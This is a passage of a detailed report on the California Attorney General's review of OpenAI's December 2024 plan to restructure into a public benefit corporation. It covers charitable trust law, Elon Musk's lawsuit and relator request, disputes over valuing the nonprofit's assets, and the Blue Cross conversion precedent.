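# The California Attorney General's early review of OpenAI's December 2024 restructuring plan

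## OpenAI's plan and California's power over charities

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, the state's chief law officer, investigated a plan to restructure OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, and that charity still controlled the company in late 2024. Under the plan, announced on 27 December 2024, a new for-profit company would run the business, while the charity would hold shares in it and do charitable work. Bonta's office supervises charities in California. It had already written to OpenAI on 6 December to ask how the company meant to move assets out of the charity, as The Markup reported in *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). OpenAI dropped the most contested part of the plan in May 2025, and that October Bonta agreed, on conditions, not to object to the rest.

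### A charity on top of a company

The charity is OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit), which its founders incorporated in Delaware and have always run from California. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In its early years, the nonprofit was a research lab with no products or revenue. OpenAI (2024) reports that donors gave it $137 million in cash, plus computing credits and discounts worth at least another $100 million.

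By 2019, OpenAI's leaders thought that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, far more than they could raise in donations. So the board created a for-profit company under the nonprofit (the for-profit arm) and took in investors, but capped what investors and employees could earn. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

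A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations called this cap "preposterously high" in its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which asked Bonta to step in. Such a cap has no effect unless the company succeeds on a scale that few companies ever have. But OpenAI said in 2019 that if it succeeded, it expected to generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. The nonprofit's claim on the surplus could therefore be worth very little or a fortune, depending on how AGI turned out.

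In the meantime, the nonprofit's share of the profits was small. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2022. The contracts are not fully public, but according to press reports that the petitioners collected, Microsoft was entitled to 75 percent of profits until it recovered its investment and 49 percent after that, up to a cap of roughly $92 billion. The nonprofit would get 2 percent until Microsoft reached its cap.

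The nonprofit controlled the for-profit arm through its board. OpenAI had warned investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, as the company's lawyers reminded Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

### The December plan, clause by clause

OpenAI set out the plan in a few sentences of a blog post. The for-profit arm would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with "ordinary shares of stock". A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit, which in this case would be OpenAI's mission. Ordinary shares have no limit on what they can earn, so the plan would have removed the caps and the nonprofit's claim on everything above them, though OpenAI didn't put it that way. The mission,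 which came first in the existing for-profit arm, would have become one of three interests for the directors to balance.

The plan also said the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". This clause caused most of the controversy. Any company runs its own operations, so control depends on who picks its directors, and OpenAI did not say who would. The Markup wrote that OpenAI had stopped short of saying that control would move to the for-profit entity. Most readers reasonably took the clause to mean that it would, because in the same passage OpenAI complained that under the existing structure the nonprofit could not "easily do more than control the for-profit", and then gave it other work. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was conducting a parallel review. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), from the Delaware Department of Justice,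 described the original proposal as one that would remove the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business.

The nonprofit would exchange its existing interest for shares in the PBC "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors". OpenAI promised this would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history. OpenAI gave no percentage or dollar figure for the stake and did not say who would choose the advisors.

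The nonprofit would use that wealth to hire a leadership team and staff to pursue charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". These were only examples, but they did not include AI safety. The nonprofit's purpose concerns how AGI turns out, and it's not obvious that grants to clinics and schools would serve it.

### The case for the plan

OpenAI argued that it needed a more conventional structure to raise capital. Major companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors willing to back it at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". According to the petition, OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. In May 2025 its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had required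 OpenAI to change it soon as a condition of their funding.

In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the investment into debt if it did not become a for-profit business within two years. To secure $40 billion in a later round, it had to complete the change by the end of 2025, Tong reported for Reuters in April 2025 in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

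OpenAI plausibly needed the money, but it is less clear that it needed this plan to raise it. According to OpenAI, investors complained that they could not get traditional, easy-to-understand equity. Conventional shares would resolve that complaint no matter who appointed the directors. OpenAI later came to a similar view. Under the version it announced on 5 May 2025 (the revised plan), the for-profit arm would still become a PBC with a capital structure that investors would recognize, but the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI told Bonta that this plan would also attract the resources it needed. The deadlines were real, but OpenAI had agreed to them before either attorney general had finished reviewing the plan.

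### What the attorney general protects

Charitable assets are property that a charity holds and may use only for its stated charitable purpose. The legal obligation that binds them to that purpose is a charitable trust, which can exist without a trust deed. Under the California cases that the petitioners cited, a charitable corporation that accepts assets holds them as though a donor had expressly limited their use. OpenAI's founders also dedicated its property irrevocably to its purposes in its 2015 certificate of incorporation.

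The attorney general enforces the obligation on the public's behalf. If a trustee steals from a family trust, the family can sue, but the beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit is all of humanity, which cannot easily do so. The California Supreme Court held in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) that the attorney general has "primary responsibility for the enforcement of charitable trusts".

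OpenAI never fully conceded that such a trust bound it. Its lawyers called the trust "purported", accepted the idea only for the sake of argument, and objected that the petitioners' cases involved different conduct, such as telemarketers raising donations by fraud and charities accused of giving assets to their own members. They were right about the facts of those cases, but that does little to undermine the rule for which the petitioners cited them. No verdict has settled how the rule applies to OpenAI. When a suit by Elon Musk, a co-founder, reached a jury in May 2026, the jurors found only that he had waited too long to sue and did not decide the charitable trust claim, as Murray and Andhov (2026) explained in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

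The office's powers come partly from common law and partly from a statute, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (the Supervision Act). The act's central provision, California Government Code section 12598, gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, for making sure that charities comply with their articles of incorporation, and for protecting the assets of "charitable trusts and public benefit corporations". The petitioners quoted the section accurately, but the last phrase could be misread, because a public benefit corporation in California law is a kind of nonprofit, unlike the for-profit PBC that OpenAI wanted to create in Delaware. The section makes the attorney general responsible for protecting the charity, including any stake it holds in a business, but not the business itself.

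The attorney general may investigate a charity's "transactions and relationships" under California Government Code § 12588 to find out whether the charity is keeping to its purposes. The office can order people to appear, give information under oath and hand over documents. The list of people it may summon ends with "or other person", so on its face the power covers investors and bankers as well as the charity. If the office finds a violation, it can go to court under § 12591, and § 12598 entitles it to recover its reasonable legal fees and expert costs from the defendants. The office may also suspend or revoke a charity's registration. But if a court finds the attorney general's suit frivolous or in bad faith, it may award the charity its costs.

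OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, but California's charity law seems to cover it. California Government Code section 12582.1 defines a charitable corporation to include "any similar foreign corporation doing business or holding property in this State" for charitable purposes, where "foreign" means from outside California. OpenAI, Inc. registered to do business in California in January 2016, joined the attorney general's registry of charities in 2017, and has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it is hard to read the definition as excluding it. The general coverage provision, section 12581, is less helpful because it covers charities over which the state "has enforcement or supervisory powers", and the question is whether California has those powers over a Delaware corporation.

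### Delaware law or California law

Bonta's power to investigate did not settle which state's law would determine whether the nonprofit had done anything wrong. American courts generally follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which only one state, normally the state of incorporation, regulates the relations among a corporation and its directors, officers and shareholders. OpenAI, Inc. is incorporated in Delaware.

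The petitioners cited *Lidow v. Superior Court* to try to avoid the internal affairs doctrine. Alexander Lidow had been chief executive of International Rectifier, a Delaware company, and sued it in California for wrongful termination. The company argued that Delaware law governed the claim. The California Court of Appeal (2012) disagreed, holding that California law applies when a company forces out an officer for complaining about possibly harmful or unethical activity. The court relied on an exception that Orrick's *California Court of Appeal Rejects Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2012) traces to the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American law. Under that exception, the law of the state of incorporation does not govern when another state has "a more significant relationship" to the parties and the transaction.

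The petitioners therefore argued that California law governs the charitable trust over the nonprofit's assets, because the nonprofit built up those assets while it was headquartered and operating in California. They accepted that Delaware law governs things like the nonprofit's bylaws and board meetings.

The line is sensible, but *Lidow* gives it little support. The case was about a fired executive and had nothing to do with charities. *California Court Acknowledges "Quasi-California Corporation" Decision* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) notes that the judges also said, in a non-binding remark, that internal governance, such as shareholders' voting rights, is a matter for the state of incorporation alone. The argument therefore seems stronger on the transfer of assets than on control. Whether a charity's directors may give up their power to appoint another company's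 board looks much like a question of internal governance, unless that power counts as a charitable asset.

OpenAI declined to argue the point. In a footnote to its reply, its lawyers wrote that the scope of the office's authority, the internal affairs doctrine and the choice between the two states' laws were "not profitably addressed" while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general. OpenAI conceded none of these points and could still raise them in a lawsuit. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) (the October 2025 agreement) partly supports each side. It states that the Supervision Act covers out-of-state nonprofits such as OpenAI's, but it defines the duties of the nonprofit's directors by Delaware law. The dispute mattered less than it might have, because Jennings had opened Delaware's review in October 2024 and both states' attorneys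 general were already at work.

### Did OpenAI need approval?

News reports often treated Bonta's consent as a legal requirement. Tong wrote that the office "needs to approve" the change, and when the review ended the Daily Journal ran the headline *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025). But in the October 2025 agreement, Bonta's office agreed only that it "shall not object". In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described an investigation, negotiations and concessions, and spoke of not opposing the plan in court.

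California's attorney general can veto some nonprofit transactions. Under section 5914 of the California Corporations Code, a nonprofit that operates or controls a health facility must get the attorney general's written consent before it makes certain deals to dispose of its assets. OpenAI runs no hospitals, and its lawyers pointed out that the section did not apply. The general rule for other charities, in section 5913, is much weaker. A nonprofit that plans to dispose of all or substantially all of its assets outside its regular activities must give the attorney general 20 days' written notice, but it need not wait for an answer.

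State regulations require only notice, not approval, when a charity disposes of "substantially all" of its assets. The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* defines that as 75 percent or more by either book value or market value, and a charity can't avoid giving notice by splitting one deal into several. Requests for approval are for narrower matters, such as loans to directors and deals in which a director has a financial interest. The regulations also mention a provision on conversion, but the December plan would have converted the for-profit arm and left the nonprofit a nonprofit. OpenAI could have disputed even the requirement to give 20 days' notice, since it is in the part of the code that governs nonprofits incorporated in California.

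Under these provisions, Bonta's office could investigate the December plan and ask a judge to stop it, but could not stop it on its own.

The difference was smaller in practice than on paper. A lawsuit filed in the middle of 2025 could easily have run past the end of the year, and the $40 billion depended on finishing by then, so OpenAI had good reason to bargain as if it needed permission. Bonta's promise in October 2025 not to object was also less final than permission would have been, because it depended on OpenAI having left out no material facts and on no material change making its information out of date.

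## What the Attorney General's office asked and said

Bonta's office said little in public while it reviewed OpenAI's plans. Its only known communications up to May 2025 were one letter to OpenAI, a few short statements to reporters and a letter turning down Elon Musk. Other information about the review comes from people who wrote to the office, from OpenAI and its opponents in court, and from anonymous sources.

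### Complaints, then talks

On 9 January 2024, almost a year before the December plan, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI. In its letter, the group's president, Robert Weissman, described how the nonprofit's board had fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, the previous November and taken him back within four days. The directors who had reportedly voted to fire him left. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and everyone who worked for OpenAI, and the employees who threatened to quit stood to gain from a share sale that his departure had put at risk. Weissman concluded that the for-profit arm might now control the nonprofit, which was supposed to control it. If so, he wanted Bonta to seek to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to other charities.

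Weissman was working from press reports and acknowledged that OpenAI's structure was not completely clear to him. Altman had recently said that the structure "clearly has some bugs in it", and Weissman, anticipating that OpenAI might try to convert, asked Bonta to start working out what the nonprofit's stake and its control of the company were worth.

Weissman wrote again on 5 March 2024, this time to Christopher Lamerdin, a deputy attorney general, as well as to Bonta. In *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*, he complained that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that OpenAI managed, and that the fund had just invested a reported $5 million in a maker of humanoid robots. A third letter followed later that year. According to Public Citizen's *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and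 Valuation*, the new evidence included the departure of OpenAI's safety leaders and its deals with companies in which Altman held substantial shares. The office does not seem to have publicly answered any of the three letters.

Ghaffary and Nayak (2024), in *OpenAI moves a step closer to shift to for-profit company*, cited two unnamed people when they reported for Bloomberg on 5 November that OpenAI was in early talks with Bonta's office about changing its structure. An anonymous source also told them that OpenAI would submit the details once it had a final proposal. OpenAI declined to comment on any talks. A spokeswoman for Bonta would not discuss them either, and said only that the office was "committed to protecting charitable assets for their intended purpose".

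The same report describes a letter of 9 October in which Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, asked OpenAI to send her its conversion plans once it had worked them out. So by early November there was a written record of Delaware's request, but the evidence for California's talks still came from anonymous sources.

### The letter of 6 December 2024

Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024, three weeks before it announced the December plan. Neither the office nor OpenAI seems to have published the letter, so the public knows it through The Markup's account of 23 January 2025.

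Lamerdin gave two legal grounds for writing. He cited clauses in OpenAI's articles of incorporation under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", and he cited the office's "responsibility to protect assets held in charitable trust". He asked about three subjects:

- OpenAI's restructuring plan
- how OpenAI intended to transfer assets out of the nonprofit
- the value of its assets

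He asked for a response by 8 January 2025. The Markup does not mention a subpoena, although the office has the power to demand documents and testimony.

The first ground is important because OpenAI's lawyers would later refuse to concede that a charitable trust binds its assets. Lamerdin wrote as though there were no doubt that one does. He was a deputy asking for information, not making a finding, and he had every reason to state the office's authority in strong terms. Still, his wording does show the office's initial position.

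When Lamerdin asked his questions on 6 December, he could have known about the plan from press reports and his office's talks with OpenAI. He could not have been reacting to the 27 December announcement, which said the PBC would run and control the business. Control is not one of the three subjects that The Markup lists, though a question about the restructuring plan could easily have covered it. Without the full text of the questions, there is not enough evidence to conclude that the office cared about money first and only later about control.

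The deadline fell 12 days after OpenAI's announcement, so a reply sent on time could have described the plan as announced. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI sent one. When The Markup asked, a spokesperson for the office answered, "To protect its integrity, we're unable to comment on an ongoing investigation." The office would presumably have said the same whether or not a reply had arrived, so we can't infer from this answer whether OpenAI met the deadline. OpenAI did not answer The Markup's questions on the record.

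The spokesperson's answer confirmed on the record that an investigation was under way. In its other statement that January, the office repeated its November line about protecting charitable assets almost word for word and added that it took this responsibility seriously.

### When did the investigation begin?

The date of Lamerdin's letter is only the latest plausible start date for the investigation. When the review ended in October 2025, Bonta said that the investigation had gone on for "the last year and a half". Taken literally, that means it began around April 2024, about eight months before the letter and five months before the press reported that OpenAI planned to restructure.

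If Bonta was being exact, his office did not open the investigation in response to the restructuring. The obvious other explanation is Public Citizen's complaint that the charity had lost control of its company. Weissman's second letter fits this explanation. He had sent his first to Bonta through the office's public inquiry unit, but by 5 March 2024 he was also addressing Lamerdin, who would write to OpenAI nine months later. This suggests that Lamerdin had the file by then, though the office may not yet have opened an investigation.

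The stated length of the review may also be rounded up, and other accounts of the timing are vaguer. In April 2026, lawyers for OpenAI (2026) told a federal court that both attorneys general had spent "over a year" on their reviews. The Delaware Attorney General's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) also puts the start of her review more than a year before October 2025. Both descriptions fit a start in the autumn of 2024, and OpenAI's also fits one in the spring. The most likely explanation is probably that the office began looking at Public Citizen's complaints in early or mid-2024 and that its inquiry turned into a review of the restructuring once OpenAI began talking to it, though no published document confirms this.

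### "Continued conversations"

After January, the office's next known statement to the press about the review came on 5 May 2025, when OpenAI announced a revised plan that would keep the nonprofit in control. O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, reported for the Associated Press that the office was reviewing the new plan. The office called the review "an ongoing matter" and said it was "in continued conversations" with the company. It gave no opinion on the change and did not claim credit for it.

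OpenAI was more forthcoming. Altman told employees that the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after "hearing from civic leaders" and after discussions with both attorneys general's offices. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta that they had discussed the company's legal position "in detail" with his office, and described the relationship as "productive cooperation". They were trying to persuade him, so they may have overstated how cooperative the relationship was, but his office would have known if the talks had not taken place. Jennings later went further and said that OpenAI had changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

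These accounts make it fairly certain that Bonta's office talked with OpenAI at length that spring, but none describes what the office asked for or what it threatened to do if OpenAI refused.

### Why Musk needed the state's permission

The office explained itself at more length in a dispute with Musk. He had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, and in August 2024 he sued the company, Altman and others in federal court. In November he expanded the suit and added as plaintiffs xAI, his AI company, which competes with OpenAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who has helped run several of his businesses.

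Musk also tried to bring Bonta into the lawsuit. The amended complaint named the attorney general as a defendant, an odd role for the official who enforces charitable trusts. According to a footnote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Musk's side did this because Bonta had not yet responded to their efforts to join him as a plaintiff. Bonta asked the court to dismiss the claim against him.

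Musk wanted the state on his side because he had trouble with standing, the right to bring a particular claim in court. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Fortune (2026) that "as a general rule" donors can't sue a charity for changing course. Musk was also no longer an insider. He had resigned as a member of OpenAI in February 2018, and Zilis had left in March 2023.

On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the restructuring until trial. Musk had argued, among other things, that OpenAI's directors were planning a deal in which they had a financial interest. She held that Musk and Zilis had no standing to make that argument, because the claim belonged to the nonprofit and they no longer had any role there.

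That left Musk with his own claim that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had accepted Musk's money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. If so, Musk's gifts might have created a charitable trust that he could enforce. But nobody had drawn up a gift agreement, and the evidence was mostly emails. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough for an injunction, and considered it "a toss-up" whether a trust existed.

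Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, noted the federal judge's view that if the donations had created a trust, the balance of equities "would certainly tip" toward Musk's side. She offered an expedited trial that autumn because of the public interest at stake, but the trial did not begin until April 2026. She thought the restructuring might be unlawful and harmful to the public, but her power to stop it depended on emails a few people had exchanged years earlier.

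An attorney general does not face that obstacle. Bonta could enforce the trust over all of the nonprofit's assets, no matter who had donated them or what Altman had promised Musk. California also allows him to authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue on the public's behalf. Musk and Zilis applied for relator status. With it, they could in principle have pursued the claims that the judge said belonged to the nonprofit, without having to prove that Musk's own gifts came with enforceable conditions.

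### The refusal of 14 April 2025

The office turned them down. The next day, OpenAI's lawyers put the decision on the public record as an attachment to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The decision, which is mostly about Musk, is the fullest account of the office's reasoning to become public in this period.

Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that the request did not serve the overall public interest of Californians. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), she added that Musk and Zilis had not explained how their suit would affect "wealthy tech executives" other than themselves. She put that phrase in quotation marks, probably because the applicants had used it in their request.

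She objected most pointedly to Musk's motives. "It appears, however, that Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use," she wrote, whereas a relator normally has "no personal stake in the relief sought". Two months earlier, an investor group led by Musk had bid $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. The office also declined to consider OpenAI's tax-exempt status, which it said was for the Internal Revenue Service to determine.

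The refusal was a win for OpenAI in the lawsuit, but none of the grounds that became public concerns whether OpenAI's plan was lawful. Noble was deciding whether Musk and Zilis should represent the public. If anything, her wording was slightly unhelpful to OpenAI, because she called what Musk was after "the charitable assets", in line with Lamerdin's letter. The office could consistently think that OpenAI's assets needed protecting and that Musk was the wrong person to protect them.

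Musk's lawyer replied the next day that the office had misunderstood the bid. Tong reported that the lawyer wrote that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. Eslinger (2025) reported in *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI* that Musk's side also told the federal court the office seemed to "misapprehend" the complaint.

The reply had some merit, because an offer that lapses if the charity stays intact is different from a plain attempt to take its assets. But Musk still had a personal stake. He was prepared to buy if the restructuring went ahead, and he owned a competitor that would benefit from anything that slowed OpenAI down.

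Later events made Noble's suspicion look better founded. In January 2026, after the judge told Musk to specify what he wanted, he asked for the nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion, according to a summary of his filing by OpenAI's lawyers. They were not neutral, but they also quoted Musk's own damages expert. Asked whether the nonprofit would be paying back some of its gains, the expert answered, "Some portion of their economic interests would transfer to Musk, yes." Musk dropped this demand in April 2026, three weeks before trial, and asked for the money to go to the charity instead. His lawyer said that he was not seeking "a single dollar for himself". Musk had earlier applied to represent the charity's beneficiaries as a relator. A relator's suit would have been on the public's behalf from the start, so he might have asked for something different in one.

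After the refusal, Musk's lawyers told the court that they wanted the office to reconsider and might otherwise seek review in state court, according to MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025). In a letter that OpenAI filed in court in June, Noble answered that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that she was replying only "as a courtesy", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

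### Musk's case without the state

Without relator status, Musk could sue only for himself. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) dismissed the claims that he and Zilis had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, for the reasons she had given in March. She denied Bonta's motion as moot because her earlier ruling had disposed of the only claim involving him. Musk's own claim for breach of charitable trust survived, and she sent it to trial in January 2026.

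The trial lasted three weeks. The jury's role was advisory, so the final decision was Judge Gonzalez Rogers's. After deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and on 18 May 2026 the judge adopted their verdict and dismissed his claims, as reported in the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The verdict did not settle whether Musk's donations had created a trust, a question that had been a toss-up in March 2025. It also did not test Lamerdin's broader premise that OpenAI holds its assets in trust regardless of who gave them. Bonta was no longer a party, and Musk's lead trial lawyer had told the judge that what the attorneys general did had "nothing to do with the issues in the case".

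## Whether the charity's assets would be kept and fairly valued

Lamerdin asked how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the nonprofit and how they were valued, to test whether the charity was about to sell its property for less than it was worth. Under OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, this property "is irrevocably dedicated to the purposes in Article THREE". Those purposes were at first to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, but since 2020 the purpose has been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The same clause forbids using any of the assets to benefit a director, an officer or any other private person.

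The December plan would have exchanged some of this property for shares in the PBC. A charity may sell what it owns, but if it accepts less than full value, the shortfall is a gift to the buyers, here OpenAI's investors and employees. Whatever the charity receives is dedicated to the same purposes as the property it sold. So the exchange could be lawful only if the nonprofit received full value and kept the proceeds in charitable use.

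The second condition requires the assets to serve the charity's own purposes, so another charitable use may not meet it. The coalition's *Petition for Attorney General Action* cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), in which a California appeals court held that a charity that had run a hospital for many years could not use its assets to fund medical clinics. Clinics are charitable, but the court wrote that "the issue is not the desirability of the new use" and asked only whether the use fitted that charity's own purposes. The December plan would have had the nonprofit work in health care, education and science. Since 2020, the nonprofit's stated purpose has included spreading the benefits of AGI, so paying for AI tutors in schools would probably qualify, but an ordinary grant to a clinic might not.

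### What the nonprofit owned

Until 2019 the nonprofit held its assets directly. These included donations, which came to almost $50 million in 2018 alone, and research results such as GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The petitioners also counted its staff as an asset, which is questionable because employees can leave, as OpenAI's threatened to do in November 2023.

In 2019 the nonprofit moved its staff, work and computing resources to the for-profit arm. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit received in return a capped equity stake equal to the fair market value of what it transferred, based on an independent valuation its board commissioned. It also held the residual stake, the right to all profits above everyone's caps. OpenAI's lawyers did not give the valuation figure or name the valuer.

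By December 2024, the nonprofit owned the capped stake, the residual stake and a management company through which it controlled the for-profit arm. It no longer owned the technology directly. OpenAI described its charitable assets as "principally" the two stakes and did not mention control. The petitioners wanted any valuation to include the right to control OpenAI.

### The petition of 9 April 2025

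More than 50 California labor and nonprofit organizations backed the petition, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. In their best argument, they accepted that the 2019 transfer was technically permissible, but only because the nonprofit's board controlled the company that received the assets. The December plan would have removed that control, so if they were right, Bonta needed to examine both transactions together.

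The petitioners cited federal tax cases for this, which concern whether a charity deserves its tax exemption. Those cases do not establish that a charity must keep control forever of anything it sells at a fair price. The argument is therefore strongest if the 2019 price was too low, or if the nonprofit accepted it because it expected to stay in control. Nobody outside OpenAI and the offices of the two attorneys general could easily check either possibility. The petitioners complained that the assets had not been tracked transparently, and that it was unclear whether the later deals that diluted the nonprofit's share had been negotiated at arm's length.

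They asked Bonta to carry out a forensic accounting and then sue. The suit would seek to:

- halt the restructuring until OpenAI had resolved the concerns about assets, control and purpose
- value the charitable assets at no less than $97.4 billion, the amount of Musk's bid
- move all of those assets to charities fully independent of OpenAI

The last demand was the most drastic, since it would have left OpenAI's nonprofit with nothing. The petitioners thought the board had shown in 2023 that it could not protect the assets. Weissman had made a related argument in Public Citizen's letter of 17 December 2024, *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*. Altman ran the company and sat on the nonprofit's board, so he would be on both sides of any negotiation. The company had also reportedly promised its new investors that the nonprofit would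 give up control, so the nonprofit seemed to have agreed to do so before anyone had settled the price.

Weissman added that an outside expert could not solve the problem, because OpenAI would be paying the expert. That goes too far, since conflicted boards often hire outside valuers, and some of those valuers do honest work. But he was right about the loss of leverage, because a valuer can estimate a fair price but cannot refuse to sell.

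### Meta's warning about start-ups

Meta, an OpenAI competitor, had urged Bonta to block the conversion in a letter on 12 December 2024. According to Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024), the company argued that approval would let start-ups enjoy the advantages of nonprofit status until they were about to become profitable, and predicted "seismic implications for Silicon Valley". The petitioners made the same point four months later. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, and the charity pays no tax on most of its income. If founders could use those benefits to build a company and then keep the profits, others would copy them.

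Meta had an obvious interest in slowing a rival, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument's weakness is that donations were tiny next to what Microsoft alone committed to the for-profit arm, where investors get no charitable deduction. The tax benefits may have mattered a great deal in the early years, but they did not fund most of OpenAI's growth.

Meta's argument also depends on how much the nonprofit is paid. If it receives full value for everything it built with tax-free money, the tax subsidy stays in charitable use and other founders would gain little by copying the restructuring. If it receives much less, Meta was right. Experts and advocates still had this worry in October 2025, when they told CalMatters, in a story carried by LAist, that the final deal could revive concerns about misuse of charitable tax exemptions.

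### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on 15 May 2025. They argued that nobody had diverted the charitable assets, because the nonprofit still held its equity and had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019. They also argued that the cases the petitioners cited involved different conduct.

This is a good answer to any claim that somebody took the assets, but a weaker one to the complaint about dilution, because a stake can lose much of its value while its owner still holds it. The lawyers wrote that the petitioners "could not" contend that the equity had been diverted, but the petitioners had questioned whether the deals that shrank the nonprofit's share were fair.

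The two sides also disagreed about whether OpenAI had told the state about the 2019 transfer. The petitioners said OpenAI should have reported it under section 5913, which requires 20 days' advance notice. OpenAI replied that it had reported the change, citing an annual filing dated 30 November 2020, some 20 months after it announced the new structure. Section 5913 may not have bound a Delaware nonprofit, but the filing OpenAI cited does not show that it complied.

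More importantly, the reply defended a different plan from the one the petitioners had attacked. They had objected to the December plan on 9 April, and OpenAI replaced it on 5 May. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers could say that the petitioners wanted to stop a restructuring "that is not being contemplated". The lawyers dismissed any valuation based on a change of control, since control would not change. They defended the nonprofit's tax status by comparing it to the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the for-profit company that makes the Firefox browser. These arguments work only if the nonprofit keeps control, so they do not explain how OpenAI would have justified the December plan or what it would have paid for control.

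Even under the revised plan, the nonprofit would give up its residual stake, which OpenAI had just named as one of its principal assets. The lawyers promised "a substantial equity stake" in exchange but did not explain how it would be calculated.

### The Blue Cross precedent

The petitioners wanted Bonta to follow California's approach from the 1990s, when nonprofit health organizations became for-profit companies. In a letter of 30 September 2024, Public Citizen (2024) called Blue Cross of California "perhaps the key precedent".

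Blue Cross, a nonprofit health insurer, created a for-profit company, WellPoint, in a 1993 restructuring. By May 1994, the state was pressing Blue Cross to do more for charity, and it had promised to donate $100 million that year and to give a foundation 22.5 percent of its stake in WellPoint (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Blue Cross later sought to become a for-profit company itself. Gary Mendoza, the state's commissioner of corporations, refused an offer of $100 million, saying it was nowhere near the value the company had built up as a charity (Governing, *Stinging the Blues*). By February 1996, regulators had required Blue Cross to dedicate its whole 80 percent stake in WellPoint to charity (Los Angeles Times, *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan*, 1996). Two new foundations received more than $3.2 billion in cash and shares, 32 times the rejected offer (Community Catalyst, *Conversion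 and Preservation of Charitable Assets*, 2004).

One of those foundations was The California Endowment, whose chief executive signed the petition against OpenAI. Its former chief executive, Robert Ross, sat on the commission OpenAI set up to advise on its charitable work.

OpenAI objected that the 1990s cases relied on section 5914, the consent rule for health facilities. That doesn't fit the Blue Cross case, because the legislature added the article containing that section to the California Corporations Code in 1996, and Mendoza, who was not the attorney general, had been pressing Blue Cross since at least 1994.

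A stronger version of the objection is that Bonta lacked the veto over OpenAI that Mendoza had over Blue Cross. Blue Cross needed Mendoza's approval to convert, so he could reject an offer and wait for a higher one. The Blue Cross case therefore supports the principle that value built up in a charity belongs to charity, but it is weak evidence that Bonta could enforce the principle as easily.

OpenAI also objected that its nonprofit, unlike Blue Cross, was not converting. That is true and strongly favors the revised plan, but it is less persuasive for the December plan, under which the nonprofit would have survived but given up the business. California had also begun to press Blue Cross after the insurer created a for-profit unit, a step that looks a lot like OpenAI's in 2019.

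The assets were easier to value in the Blue Cross case because WellPoint's shares were publicly traded. OpenAI had no public shares, and its nonprofit owned a kind of claim that investors rarely trade.

### How much was the nonprofit's stake worth?

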